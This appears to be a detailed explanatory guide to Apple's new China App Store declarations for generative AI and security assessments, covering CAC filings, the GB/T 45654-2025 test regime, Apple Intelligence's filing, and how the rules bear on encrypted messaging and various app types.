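Apple hasn't said why it introduced the forms when it did, and TechNode gives no reason. None of the rules explains the date well. When TechNode published its report on November 17, the deep synthesis provisions had been in force for almost four years and the Labeling Measures for more than 14 months. If Apple had simply been responding to Article 7, the forms would probably have appeared around September 2025, when the Measures took effect.

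The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect more than ten months before the forms became known, and the companion rules took effect four months before. But Apple doesn't cite the companion rules or ask for the assessment they require.

The campaign is the most plausible trigger for Apple's declarations. It targeted missing filings, which Apple now asks about, and it prompted at least one rival store to add a similar check. Apple would have needed time to design the forms, write instructions and train staff, so a decision over the summer could easily have led to a launch in November.

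There are reasons for doubt, though. The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) describes the CAC's campaign as the latest in an annual series, and the previous year's campaign produced no known equivalent from Apple. The CAC may also have contacted Apple privately, before or after the campaign, and that contact would not appear in the public record.

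Alternatively, Apple may have added the China forms in November because it was already updating its compliance questions. Earlier that month, it announced worldwide questions about dating and location sharing, which AppleInsider's *Apps with dating & location sharing features must be disclosed* (2026) attributed to increasing regulation around the world. This would help explain the timing, but not why Apple decided to ask for Chinese filings at all.

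The January 31, 2027 deadline gives little indication of which rule applies. It doesn't match the effective date of any of these rules, and the CAC's published accounts of the campaign don't mention it. Apple also used January 31 for its 2026 age-rating deadline, so it may have chosen the date itself.

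## How does an AI service get a filing number?

A company gets a filing number by applying to China's cyberspace authorities. There are three procedures, and which one a company needs depends mainly on whether it runs an AI model itself or uses someone else's. The three are easy to confuse, partly because the Chinese word for filing, 备案, appears in the names of two of them and in the name of the ICP filing that new apps need.

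AppInChina, an agency that sells help with Chinese filings, says in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that the generative AI filing covers models a company has developed, fine-tuned or deployed independently. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on more specialized data. A company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own servers would therefore seem to need its own filing, even if the model's creator already has one.

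Registration is for companies whose apps call a filed model, typically by sending each question to the model owner's servers and showing the answer. The Cyberspace Administration of China makes its local offices responsible for these apps, according to its November 20 notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

The algorithm filing is older and broader. It covers algorithms that recommend, rank or filter content as well as those that generate it.

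A company that trains a chatbot and offers it to the public needs a generative AI filing, and usually an algorithm filing too. If a recipe app sends users' questions to that chatbot, its developer would normally register the app. A video app that picks clips for each viewer but generates nothing may need an algorithm filing, although its developer can answer No to Apple's question about AI content.

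| | Generative AI filing | Algorithm filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | A company that develops, fine-tunes or runs a model for the public | A company whose algorithm generates, recommends or ranks content and could influence opinion | A company whose app calls a filed model |
| Where | Local CAC office, then the national CAC | The CAC's online algorithm filing system | Local CAC office |
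| Main documents | Safety assessment report and test materials | Details of the service and algorithm, and a self-assessment report | Local offices set the details |
| Time | No known official limit | 30 working days for a complete application | No known national limit |
| Result | Filing number (备案号) | Number marked 网信算备 | Launch number (上线编号) |

### The algorithm filing

The algorithm filing has the clearest timetable of the three procedures. Under the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company must apply within ten working days of starting its service. It submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes for the public record. The authorities then have 30 working days to issue a number and publish the filing if the documents are complete, or to refuse and explain why if anything is missing.

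A developer who submitted a complete application on Monday, December 7, 2026, should therefore have a number by about January 19, 2027. That leaves Apple only 12 days to check the number before its deadline. A single missing document could use up most of those six weeks.

Apple is also stricter than these rules on timing. The rules let a company launch a service and apply afterwards, but Apple won't allow a new AI app into the mainland store until its developer has a filing number.

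Applying is free, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*, although the agency recommends paying for help and offers to secure the filing for companies without a Chinese entity. A developer who accepts such an offer should ask whose name will appear in the public record. If it's the agency's, Apple would presumably want an authorization document from the agency.

### How a company applies for a generative AI filing

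A company applies for a generative AI filing through its local CAC office, and the national CAC completes the filing. The package usually includes an application form, a report on the company's own safety assessment, the user agreement, the instructions for people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Local offices may ask for more.

This safety assessment differs from the security assessment in Apple's second form, which companies submit through the public security platform. The names are confusing in Chinese too, because 安全 means both "safety" and "security".

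The Interim Measures set no time limit for the generative AI filing. The CAC regularly announces how many services have completed the filing but not when they applied, so its totals can't be used to work out the average wait. The filing seems more likely to take months than weeks, because two levels of the regulator are involved and the applicant has to prepare thousands of test questions before it can begin any assessment. A developer starting from nothing in December would be unwise to count on having a number by January 31.

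The current standard for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, offers an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but its introduction lists filing and registration among its purposes, so an applicant has little reason to ignore it.

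The standard's main text contains the general duties and one important pass rate, 90% for generated answers. Most of the sample sizes and the pass rates for refusals appear in an appendix of reference methods. A local office might accept another method, but following the appendix is safer. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

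### Tests on training data, answers and refusals

The tests cover 31 safety risks. Eight are types of content that the standard treats as contrary to "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Another nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven harm other people's rights, including their privacy and reputation. The remaining two are inaccurate and unhelpful content in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information services.

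A company first prepares its materials. It compiles at least 10,000 keywords and updates the list at least once a week. It also writes at least 3,000 test questions and updates them at least once a month:

- 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks
- 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer
- 500 questions that it should answer

The first set needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks involving core values or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, so the company can choose the topics of the other 870.

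The 500 questions that the model should answer are meant to prevent excessive caution, so a chatbot that avoids every question about Chinese history would fail. The questions must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and national heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

Before collecting training data, a company takes a random sample from each source, such as a website or a public dataset. It must not collect from a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", which mainly means it contains any of the first 29 risks. After collecting the data, the company samples each source again and applies the same limit.

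The company then filters all the data and tests the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 random items, and software checks at least 10% of the total.

Testers also check where the data came from. If the company gathered data itself, they look for collection records on at least 1,000 items. They check another 100 for material whose owners had forbidden collection, for example through a website's instructions to automated crawlers. Foreign data is allowed, but the company must combine it with Chinese data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard doesn't define.

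People and software each check the model's responses to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random from the 2,000. People also check its responses to at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal sets.

| What is tested | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
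| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Answers have a lower pass rate than training data, probably because the questions target the risks, while the data is a random sample of everything the company wants to use.

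The model has to pass all four tests of answers and refusals, and its images and videos must carry the required labels. The labeling requirement is some evidence that Apple relies on the authorities to check labels.

### A chatbot that passes and one that fails

A hypothetical travel chatbot has training data, labels and documents that all meet the standard. Its developer tests one version, then makes the filter much stricter, hoping to impress the regulator, and tests it again.

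| Test | Original version | Stricter version | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, checked by people | 931 | 972 | At least 900 |
| Acceptable answers out of 1,000, checked by software | 918 | 965 | At least 900 |
| Refusals out of 300 questions it should refuse | 288 | 298 | At least 285 |
| Refusals out of 300 questions it should answer | 12 | 21 | At most 15 |
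| Result | Pass | Fail | |

The stricter version does better on the first three tests but fails because it refuses 7% of the ordinary questions. For instance, it might decline to explain why a temple was rebuilt, because the question mentions religion.

A refusal would presumably count as acceptable in the first two tests, since it contains none of the risky content. Without the limit on refusals, a developer could therefore score very well with a chatbot that answered almost nothing.

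A model can pass even if it fails every question about one risk, because the rates are averages. If 50 of the 2,000 questions are about ethnic hatred, the minimum number, a model that answered all 50 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would still score about 97.5%. It could also pass the refusal test, where the minimum is 20 questions per risk out of 500. If it refused none of the 20 questions on ethnic hatred but all the others, it would score about 96%, just above the limit.

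The results also depend on how hard the questions are, and the company writes them itself, so two models with the same score might have been given very different tests. Regulators and outside evaluators can also use the standard as a reference, and could apply the same methods with their own questions. That would be a better test, since the developer couldn't train the model on those questions beforehand.

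### How many services have a number?

According to the CAC's notice, which gives the latest official totals, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing and local offices had registered 955 apps or functions by October 31, 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), NetEase and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reported the CAC's earlier figures.

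| Date | Filed services | Registered apps or functions |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, the number of filed services grew by about two-thirds, while the number of registrations more than doubled. Filings were fairly steady, with 120 in May and June, 124 in July and August, and 133 in September and October. Registrations jumped from 133 in July and August to 224 in September and October.

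Apple's forms probably did not cause the jump, because the first known report of them came more than two weeks after the period ended. The CAC's campaign against unfiled AI services is a more plausible cause, although the growth might reflect more companies building apps on existing models.

The 1,245 filings don't match apps one-to-one, because a single filed model can power many apps and some filings cover features built into phones. One of the filings completed in September and October was for a companion service, the kind of AI that the new July 2026 rules cover.

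Local offices publish their additions in batches. Headlines on Yicai's site show that Shanghai announced newly registered services on July 16, August 3, August 31 and November 9, between 4 and 13 at a time. Beijing announced 106 in one batch in November. A developer may receive a number before it is announced, but if Apple checks numbers against a public list, the number might not appear there until the next batch, which could be several weeks later.

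### Apple's own filing

The CAC published the filing for Apple Intelligence on July 15, 2026, along with six others for generative AI services that run on phones. The record lists Apple's service as "Apple智能". Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reported that the regulator had never cleared AI models designed specifically for smartphones until then. The other six filings came from Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Samsung and ZTE, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper. Caixin's list has Nubia, a ZTE phone brand, instead of ZTE.

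Apple's Shanghai subsidiary holds the filing under the number Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057. The first two parts are the city and the service's name ("zhineng" is Chinese for "intelligence"). The digits look like a date, June 16, 2025, followed by the serial number 0057.

No official explanation of the digits seems to be available, so they don't show how long Apple waited. They could mean that Apple applied on that date and waited 13 months, but they might refer to some other step in the process or not contain a date at all. Even if Apple's wait were known, it would be a poor guide for an ordinary chatbot, because Apple was in the first group of phone makers to complete this kind of filing.

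The standard has extra requirements for AI that runs on a device. Users must activate the service through an official channel, and the device needs a security module that checks generated content, for example against a list of keywords. The module must keep safety logs, which it can upload or let someone export from the device. The company must also update the keywords regularly and fix security flaws in the model.

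Apple's design appears to follow these requirements. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that devices sold in mainland China download a local content filter. These devices keep the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence even when the owner travels abroad. Requests that need a server go to Chinese servers instead of Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

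### What Alibaba and Baidu do

Apple and Alibaba have both confirmed that Alibaba supplies its Qwen models. Users can access Qwen through Siri, Apple's writing tools and Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera sees. For example, they could ask Siri about a PDF or use "Compose with Qwen" to create a text from a short description. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that Apple will ask for permission before sending a question, document or image to Qwen. Alibaba says it won't train its models on these requests or the responses.

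Baidu's role is less certain. In July, an unnamed source told National Business Daily that Baidu would work on AI search and on improving the Chinese version of Siri. Apple hadn't yet commented publicly on its partners. China Daily's article on Apple's October announcement doesn't mention Baidu, and in December MacDailyNews still described its involvement as "reported".

Apple has a full filing even though much of the AI comes from Alibaba. If Apple Intelligence only sent requests to Qwen's servers, registration would normally be enough. Apple probably needed the filing because some of the models run on the phone, which would count as deploying them independently. The published record doesn't list the models the filing covers.

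### A filing didn't mean a launch

Apple Intelligence hadn't launched publicly in mainland China as of December 2, 2026, more than four months after the filing. MacDailyNews reported that day that Apple planned to release the first features in December with iOS 27.3.

Apple needed network access permits as well as the CAC's approval. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, relays a South China Morning Post report that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had recently issued the permits, which allowed Apple to add Alibaba's Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang models to its newest iPhones and some earlier ones. App developers wouldn't normally need such a permit because it concerns the phones.

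The features reached developers on November 3, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026). China Daily gives the date as November 4, probably because of the time difference. The first public version will include translation, notification and email summaries, and a tool for removing objects from photos, but not the more advanced Siri AI or the image generator Image Playground.

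Only iPhones will get the features at first. Apple's filing has covered tablets and laptops since November, but MacDailyNews reported in December that iPads and Macs were still waiting for regulatory approval. It's unclear whether Apple needs another permit for them or MacDailyNews missed the change to the filing. The CAC's Shanghai office didn't mention headsets, so Apple may need to amend the filing again to cover the Vision Pro.

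### Does Apple accept a registration?

No public statement from Apple or report from a developer seems to settle whether Apple accepts a registration in place of a filing. Apple's instructions for the AI content declaration mention only a Large Language Model filing and an algorithm filing.

The omission could affect many registered apps, because their developers have launch numbers and Apple's form asks for a filing number. The CAC distinguishes between the two. It requires AI apps to show the name of the model they use, with a filing number or a launch number, in a prominent place or on the product details page.

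Apple may have left out registration because it expects developers of registered apps to use the model's filing number. A registered app by definition calls a filed model, so a suitable number always exists. Entering that number, with the model owner's authorization, fits Apple's instructions and is probably the safest way to complete the form.

If a developer enters the launch number instead, Apple's staff might recognize and accept it, or they might look for it among the filings, fail to find it and reject the declaration.

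The model's filing number doesn't show that the app itself is registered. The developer of the recipe app could give Apple the chatbot's filing number and a valid letter from its owner without contacting the local CAC office. That would meet Apple's requirements, but the CAC also expects the app to be registered. Conversely, a developer who has completed the registration could fail Apple's check for lack of a letter.

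A developer with an algorithm filing might also be able to complete the form with that filing's number, but the filing wouldn't replace the registration either. Apple doesn't explain whether the number must belong to the algorithm that generates the content. In principle, a developer could enter the number of an old filing for a recommendation feed when submitting a new chatbot, and Apple would have to check the public record to notice the mismatch.

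## What is the security assessment, and why does it cover encrypted messaging?

In the security assessment, a company reports on its own service and the authorities review the report. The assessment is older than any of China's rules on generative AI. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued the provisions behind it on November 15, 2018, as Sabio notes in *Provisions on the Security Assessment of Internet-based Information Services*, and they took effect 15 days later. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Security Assessment of Internet-based information services* lists them as still valid.

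The provisions apply to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", a phrase that later AI rules reuse without defining. Article 2 comes closest to defining it. In DigiChina's English *Translation* (2018), the article lists services such as forums, blogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos and live streaming, plus any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could incite people to take part in particular activities.

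A single function can be enough to require an assessment. If the developer of a hiking app adds a group chat for planning trips, the provisions seem to require one, even though the app is mainly a collection of maps. The provisions set no minimum number of users.

### When is a report due?

| What happens | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|
| A service of this kind launches, or an existing service adds such a function | Before the launch |
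| New technology greatly changes how a service works, and with it the service's influence on opinion or power to mobilize people | Before the launch |
| User numbers rise markedly, with the same effect | Within 30 working days |
| Illegal or harmful information spreads, and existing safeguards struggle to control it | Within 30 working days |
| The CAC or police, at city level or higher, demand an assessment in writing | Within 30 working days |

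The provisions give no figure for a marked rise in users, so a company has to judge when its growth requires a new report.

An app may need more than one assessment over its life. Apple asks for a completed report but doesn't mention a limit on its age, so a developer could presumably upload one from 2021 for an app that has since grown tenfold. Apple might accept it even if the developer should have submitted a new report to the authorities years ago.

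It is less clear whether a service that was already running in November 2018 and has hardly changed since ever needed an assessment. The translation refers to services that "are online", but the report is due before a service goes online, so the launch probably triggers the requirement. Apple's form makes no exception for old apps.

### What goes into the report

The company examines whether its service is legal and whether its safeguards work. Article 5 lists eight subjects for the company to focus on. Some are ordinary management questions, such as whether it has enough security staff and content reviewers and handles complaints promptly. Others concern how it verifies users' real identities, what logs it keeps of their activity, and how it deals with illegal or harmful information in posts, group chats and even nicknames.

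The company also examines how it protects personal data and guards against "losing control over social mobilization". The last two subjects are its arrangements for giving technical and data support to the CAC, and to the police and state security agencies.

The company must fix any weakness it finds. Once the service passes, the company writes the report, which describes the service, its equipment and licenses, the safeguards and the conclusion. Every report should therefore be favorable, and the outcome depends on whether officials accept it.

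The provisions set no pass rates, unlike the standard for generative AI filings. For example, they don't specify how many harmful posts a forum's moderators may miss.

### How officials review it

The company submits the report to its local CAC office and police, at city level or higher, through the National Internet Security Management Service Platform. The provisions don't specify which office counts as local for a company based outside China.

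Officials start with a written review. They can ask for clarification, or order a new assessment if the report has gaps or the method was clearly unsuitable. They also inspect the company on site if they think it necessary. The CAC and the police should normally do this together, and they must not disrupt the company's regular business. When a service poses larger risks to national security or public order, provincial or national authorities bring in experts. The police have separate inspection powers under DigiChina's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018), which took effect earlier the same month.

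The authorities have no time limit for any of these steps. Huawei refers developers to the local CAC office and police for updates on their review. A developer who submits a report in December 2026 therefore can't tell whether the result will arrive before Apple's deadline.

If a company refuses to do an assessment, the authorities publish a notice on the platform that the company's service has security risks, then supervise and inspect it. The provisions don't set a fine, although officials can use other laws to punish any illegal activity they find.

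Officials must keep confidential any trade secrets they learn. The provisions don't extend that duty to app stores, which may be one reason Apple tells developers to redact their documents.

### What Huawei checks

Huawei's app store asks for the same two documents as Apple, a report and a screenshot from the platform, but explains the requirements in more detail. Its explanation is useful for judging what Apple might accept, though Apple could well be stricter or more lenient.

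The developer can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. In a self-assessment, the report must name the app's own company as the assessor, and the person in charge must work there. If a third party does it, both the assessor and the person in charge must come from the third party.

Huawei requires the service name in the report and the screenshot to match the app's name, and the company name to match the developer's. If the hiking company assessed its app under a working title and renamed it just before release, the assessment would not meet Huawei's rules, even though it covered the same software.

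The screenshot must show either an on-site inspection result of "Passed" or a review status of "Approved". Apple's wording, "pass" or "passed review", probably refers to the same two results. If so, a developer whose report was approved in a document review wouldn't need to request an on-site inspection just to satisfy Apple.

A company can't use another company's report because, according to Huawei, each provider has to assess its own service and take responsibility for the result. A studio that sells the same chat app to 20 clients, each under its own name, would need 20 reports.

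The provisions cover services that could influence public opinion, whether or not they have ever caused trouble. Huawei's English page poorly translates this as apps "that destabilize public opinions", so a developer might reasonably conclude that a harmless discussion forum doesn't count.

### The other safety assessment

The safety self-assessment in a generative AI filing is a separate exercise, and passing one doesn't replace the other.

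| | Security assessment | Safety self-assessment for a filing |
|---|---|---|
| What the company examines | A service and how the company runs it | A model, its training data and its answers |
| Typical evidence | Identity checks, logs, staff, handling of complaints | Keyword lists, test questions, pass rates |
| Who receives it | CAC and police, through the platform | Local CAC office, then the national CAC |
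| Where Apple asks about it | Security assessment declaration | Only indirectly, through the filing number |
| Can a developer rely on another company's? | No, according to Huawei | Yes, with the model owner's authorization |

A company needs both if it offers the public a chatbot that is based on its own model and could influence opinion. Huawei cites the Interim Measures and the deep synthesis provisions among the legal grounds for the report it requests.

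If the chatbot runs on another company's filed model, the model's owner has already done the safety self-assessment, but the developer still needs a security assessment for the app. Small developers who get a letter from the model's owner could wrongly assume that it covers both of Apple's forms.

An algorithm filing depends on the same threshold of influence over the public as the security assessment, according to Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions*. A developer who gives Apple the number of their own algorithm filing but answers No on the security assessment form may therefore need to explain the apparent inconsistency.

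### Does any rule name encrypted messaging?

No published Chinese rule seems to single out end-to-end encrypted messaging for a security assessment. Apple gives such messaging as an example of a feature that needs an assessment, but cites only "applicable local laws and regulations". Next to this, Apple links to the platform and to the Interim Measures, which are about generative AI. The 2018 provisions don't mention encryption either.

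These rules are still the most likely basis. Their list of services includes chat rooms and communication groups, with no exception for encrypted ones. The CAC also cited Article 3 of the rules when it had Apple remove Bitchat, an encrypted messenger, according to MacTech's *Apple removes Bitchat from its Chinese App Store* (2026). But Bitchat works without accounts, servers or an internet connection, and downloads rose during protests in several countries, according to Mendes's *Apple pulls Jack Dorsey’s messaging app from the Chinese App Store*. Any of these could have worried the CAC more than the encryption.

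It is also unclear from the provisions why Apple chose encryption as its example. The list covers unencrypted group chats as clearly as encrypted ones. It is less clear whether the list covers a messenger that only allows private conversations between two people, with or without encryption.

Encryption might matter because of the rule on new technology. If a messenger with large groups switched to end-to-end encryption, officials could argue that organizers would speak more freely and that the app's power to mobilize people had changed. The authorities may also have mentioned encrypted messaging to Apple privately. Apple introduces its examples with "such as", so the answer for an unencrypted chat app isn't necessarily No.

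### What can an encrypted messenger supply?

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipient's phone has the key to unscramble it. The company's servers pass the message on but can't read it. They may still handle other information, such as who sent the message and when.

| What the assessment covers | What an encrypted messenger could supply | What it couldn't supply |
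|---|---|---|
| Real identities | Identity checks when users sign up | Nothing, unless it is anonymous by design |
| Activity logs | Accounts, times, network addresses and device details | Data that it has chosen not to collect |
| Records of what users send | Scrambled messages | Readable messages |
| Illegal content in names and profiles | Checks on any text its servers can read | Checks on profiles that it also encrypts |
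| Illegal content in conversations | Action on messages that recipients report | Its own monitoring of what people write |
| Control over mobilization | Limits on group size and forwarding | Knowledge of what a group is planning |
| Support for the authorities | Account details and logs | Decrypted messages |

Encryption therefore conflicts with only part of the assessment. An encrypted workplace messenger that checks employees' identities, logs their activity and limits the size of groups could meet most of the requirements. Those it would fail to meet mainly concern the content of messages.

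Services built for privacy would have much more trouble meeting these requirements. Signal allows groups of up to 1,000 members, but its App Store description says it can't read messages or listen to calls, and that it knows nothing about its users or the people they talk to. It would struggle to produce the logs, let alone the messages. Bitchat has no accounts to verify and no central server to store records.

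A company could keep a spare decryption key, or have the app scan messages on the phone before encrypting them. Either would make the assessment easier to pass, but it would also break, or at least badly weaken, the promise that only the sender and recipient can read a message.

The provisions don't specify how much of this is enough. They require companies to assess how well their measures work, and DigiChina describes the CAC as more interested in outcomes than processes. On a generous reading, a messenger with small groups and quick responses to complaints might pass. But the provisions explicitly include records of the information users spread, so an official who wanted readable messages would have grounds to object. Apple gives no example of an encrypted messenger that has passed.

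### The authorities' reasons

The stated aims of the 2018 provisions are to protect national security, social order and the public interest. According to Apple's statement in Hong Kong Free Press' *Apple removes WhatsApp, Threads from App Store in China on government orders* (2024), the CAC cited "national security concerns" when it ordered Apple to remove WhatsApp in 2024. Neither the stated aims nor the reason given to Apple explains what the authorities dislike about encryption.

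The Ministry of Public Security makes a more detailed case for controlling private communication alongside its draft *网络犯罪防治法* (2026), a proposed law on cybercrime. The ministry argues that crime has moved online and now depends on an industry of suppliers who provide equipment, technical help and payment services. It says that punishing individual crimes afterwards can't keep up, so internet companies should be the "first line of defense". The draft particularly targets online fraud. Caixin's *China Proposes New Law to Dismantle Cybercrime Supply Chains* (2026) mentions anonymous SIM cards and bank accounts among the supplies the ministry wants to cut off.

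The draft would require people to give their real identities to use instant messaging. Under Article 51, network operators would have to give the police and state security agencies technical interfaces and help with decryption. A company that failed to do so could be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $725,000) in serious cases, and the authorities could close its app.

The draft would apply the same maximum fine to app stores that neglect their own duties. Article 40 would require them to detect and deal with apps that lack a license or filing. If the law passed in this form, Apple would face a specific penalty for neglecting these checks. The current AI rules don't include one.

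### Objections from privacy advocates and lawyers

Critics dispute what "security" means in the 2018 provisions. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media policy, argued when the provisions came out that they were meant to make the internet politically safer for the government and the Communist Party, not safer for users. The text partly supports this. It calls for companies to protect personal data, but it gives much more space to identifying users, recording their activity and controlling what they spread.

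Human Rights Watch, in *China* (2026), accepts that fraud and child sexual abuse material are legitimate concerns for the police, but objects that the draft law's powers are too broad. It warns that forced decryption without safeguards could lead to mass surveillance, and that real-name rules discourage people from speaking freely. It also cites a UN expert's view that requiring companies to monitor content proactively violates privacy and can amount to censorship before publication. The same objection would apply to scanning messages on people's phones.

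Cryptographers have long objected on more practical grounds that a company can't build a way in for the police alone. If it keeps spare keys, a hacker or a dishonest employee could steal them and put every user at risk.

Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, goes further and reads the draft as a ban on end-to-end encrypted messaging apps. Article 14 would prohibit illegally supplying or using tools that can evade official supervision, and Nie counts encrypted messengers among them. This seems to overstate the text, which doesn't name encrypted messengers. The ban would cover tools that provincial or national police had designated together with other regulators, though the draft wouldn't prevent them from designating encrypted messengers. Nie expected the law to pass by late 2027, possibly with some details softened.

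Chinese legal scholars 崔, 李 and 韩 (2016) also raised concerns about a duty to help with decryption in an earlier draft law, in *《网络安全法(草案二次审议稿)》第27条修改建议*. They saw a conflict between the power to investigate crime and the right to private communication. They didn't reject the duty, but wanted judicial authorities to obtain private information only where necessary and in proportion to the case. Article 51 of the 2026 draft doesn't mention judicial approval and leaves the detailed requirements to the police ministry and other departments.

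## Which apps must answer yes, and what can their developers do?

A developer must answer Yes on the AI content declaration if people in mainland China can use AI in the app to generate or alter content. Apple lists no exemption for AI that runs on the phone, for free models or for small developers. It hasn't published worked examples, so the answers in this table are interpretations of its instructions and the Chinese rules.

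| App | AI content declaration | Security assessment declaration | Documents | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator with no AI | No | No | None | Almost certain |
| Chatbot calling a filed Chinese model | Yes | Very likely Yes | Model's filing number and name, owner's authorization, assessment report and screenshot | High |
| The same chatbot calling a US model | Yes | Very likely Yes | The same, but the model has no known filing | High |
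| Photo editor that swaps faces on the phone | Yes | Probably Yes | Filing for the algorithm, assessment report and screenshot | High for the first form, moderate for the second |
| App running a downloaded open-weight model | Yes, if it generates content | Probably Yes | Probably the developer's own filing, assessment report and screenshot | Moderate |
| Game that generates dialogue during play | Yes | Probably Yes | As for a chatbot | Fairly high |
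| Game with fixed dialogue that AI wrote earlier | Probably No | Unclear | None if both answers are No | Low |
| App with its AI switched off in mainland China | No | No | None | High |

A No on the second form assumes that the app has no other feature that needs an assessment, such as encrypted messaging.

### One chatbot, two models

Suppose a developer has built a chatbot for practicing English, which sends each message to a model on another company's servers. If that model is Chinese and has been filed, the developer can complete both forms. Many such models are available, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, which had both been filed by March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The developer gives Apple the model's filing number and a letter from its owner, completes a security assessment for the app itself,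 and registers the app with the local CAC office.

A chatbot's developer should plan to answer yes on the second form, because Huawei cites the generative AI rules as grounds for requesting the same report. There is a little doubt because Apple's example is "distributing" AI-generated content, and a chatbot that answers one person at a time arguably doesn't distribute anything.

If the chatbot calls a US model instead, the answers are the same but the developer can't supply the documents. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is known to have a filing. All three companies also leave mainland China off their lists of places where their APIs are available, so they are unlikely to write a letter authorizing an app there. Routing the messages through a server in Singapore might get the chatbot working, but the developer still wouldn't have a filing number.

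Apple took the same position in 2023. According to AppleMagazine, Apple told the developer of OpenCat, an app for using ChatGPT, that the service needed a license in China.

Foreign-owned services can be filed. Samsung's Galaxy AI was among the seven phone services on the CAC's July 2026 list, and 手机之家's *网信部门公示7款手机端侧生成式人工智能备案，三星盖乐世AI上榜* (2026) presented it as a sign that foreign phone brands were adapting to Chinese rules. But Galaxy AI comes with Samsung's phones, so its filing doesn't give the English tutor a foreign model to call.

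In 2024, a senior official at the regulator, the CAC, told the Financial Times that foreign device makers would face a "difficult and long process" with their own models, but a simple one if they used approved Chinese models, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China* (2024). The official was talking about phones, and app developers may have a different experience. But the advice fits Apple's forms, which let a developer rely on a Chinese company's filing.

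### Does AI on the phone count?

The developer of a photo editor that swaps faces clearly must answer Yes on the first form, because Apple lists face alteration among its examples. This applies even if the pictures never leave the phone.

If the developer built the face-swapping algorithm, an algorithm filing is the natural document to submit. The CAC's online system has a category for such algorithms, "generation and synthesis (deep synthesis)" (Han Kun, 2023). If the developer bought the algorithm from another company, Apple would want that company's authorization. Both companies must file with the CAC, so Apple might accept the supplier's filing number even if the developer still has to make its own filing.

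The answer on the security assessment is less certain. An editor that only saves pictures to the phone doesn't obviously distribute them. But the deep synthesis provisions require an assessment of tools that edit faces, and Apple's examples aren't a complete list. A developer who adds a public gallery where users share their face swaps would have a much weaker case for answering No.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, usually for free. Developers can run such models on an iPhone with Apple's MLX or Core AI software, according to a reply in the Apple Developer Forums thread *Recommended App Store distribution strategy for apps that require Foundation Models*. Many of the most popular ones are Chinese, and their creators have filings for their own services. A developer using one of these models might be tempted to enter its creator's filing number and upload the model's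 license.

Relying on an open license would probably fail because it gives permission to everyone without naming the developer, and it is unlikely to contain a filing number. The model's creator could write a separate letter, but has little reason to do so for someone who isn't a customer. According to AppInChina, the developer also needs a separate generative AI filing because it is running the model independently.

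The CAC's lists show that AI isn't exempt just because it runs on a device. After the seven phone services in July, the CAC listed three more in September, from Honor, Xiaomi and the AI company StepFun (魏 and 鲁, 2026, *3款手机端侧生成式AI服务完成备案，荣耀、小米、阶跃在列*). These listings are still weak evidence about small apps, because a phone maker offers AI to millions of people. A developer with 300 users could argue that the app has no influence on public opinion and needs no filing, but Apple's form has no space for that argument.

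### AI-written dialogue in a game

If a player can type a question to a shopkeeper in a game and a model generates the reply, the game contains a chatbot, and the developer should answer Yes.

In the other, a writer used AI to draft the shopkeeper's lines two years ago and saved them in the game. Every player sees the same text, and the game can't generate anything new. Apple asks whether the app offers "AI-generation or Synthetic services", so "No" seems to be the right answer on the first form.

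The second form is harder, because a game with AI-written lines literally distributes AI-generated content. Apple probably didn't mean to include such games, since a travel guide with one AI-generated illustration would then need a security assessment too. A developer who wants to be sure could ask the CAC or replace the lines.

### Switching the AI off

Apple doesn't specify how thoroughly a developer must disable or geoblock a feature before answering No.

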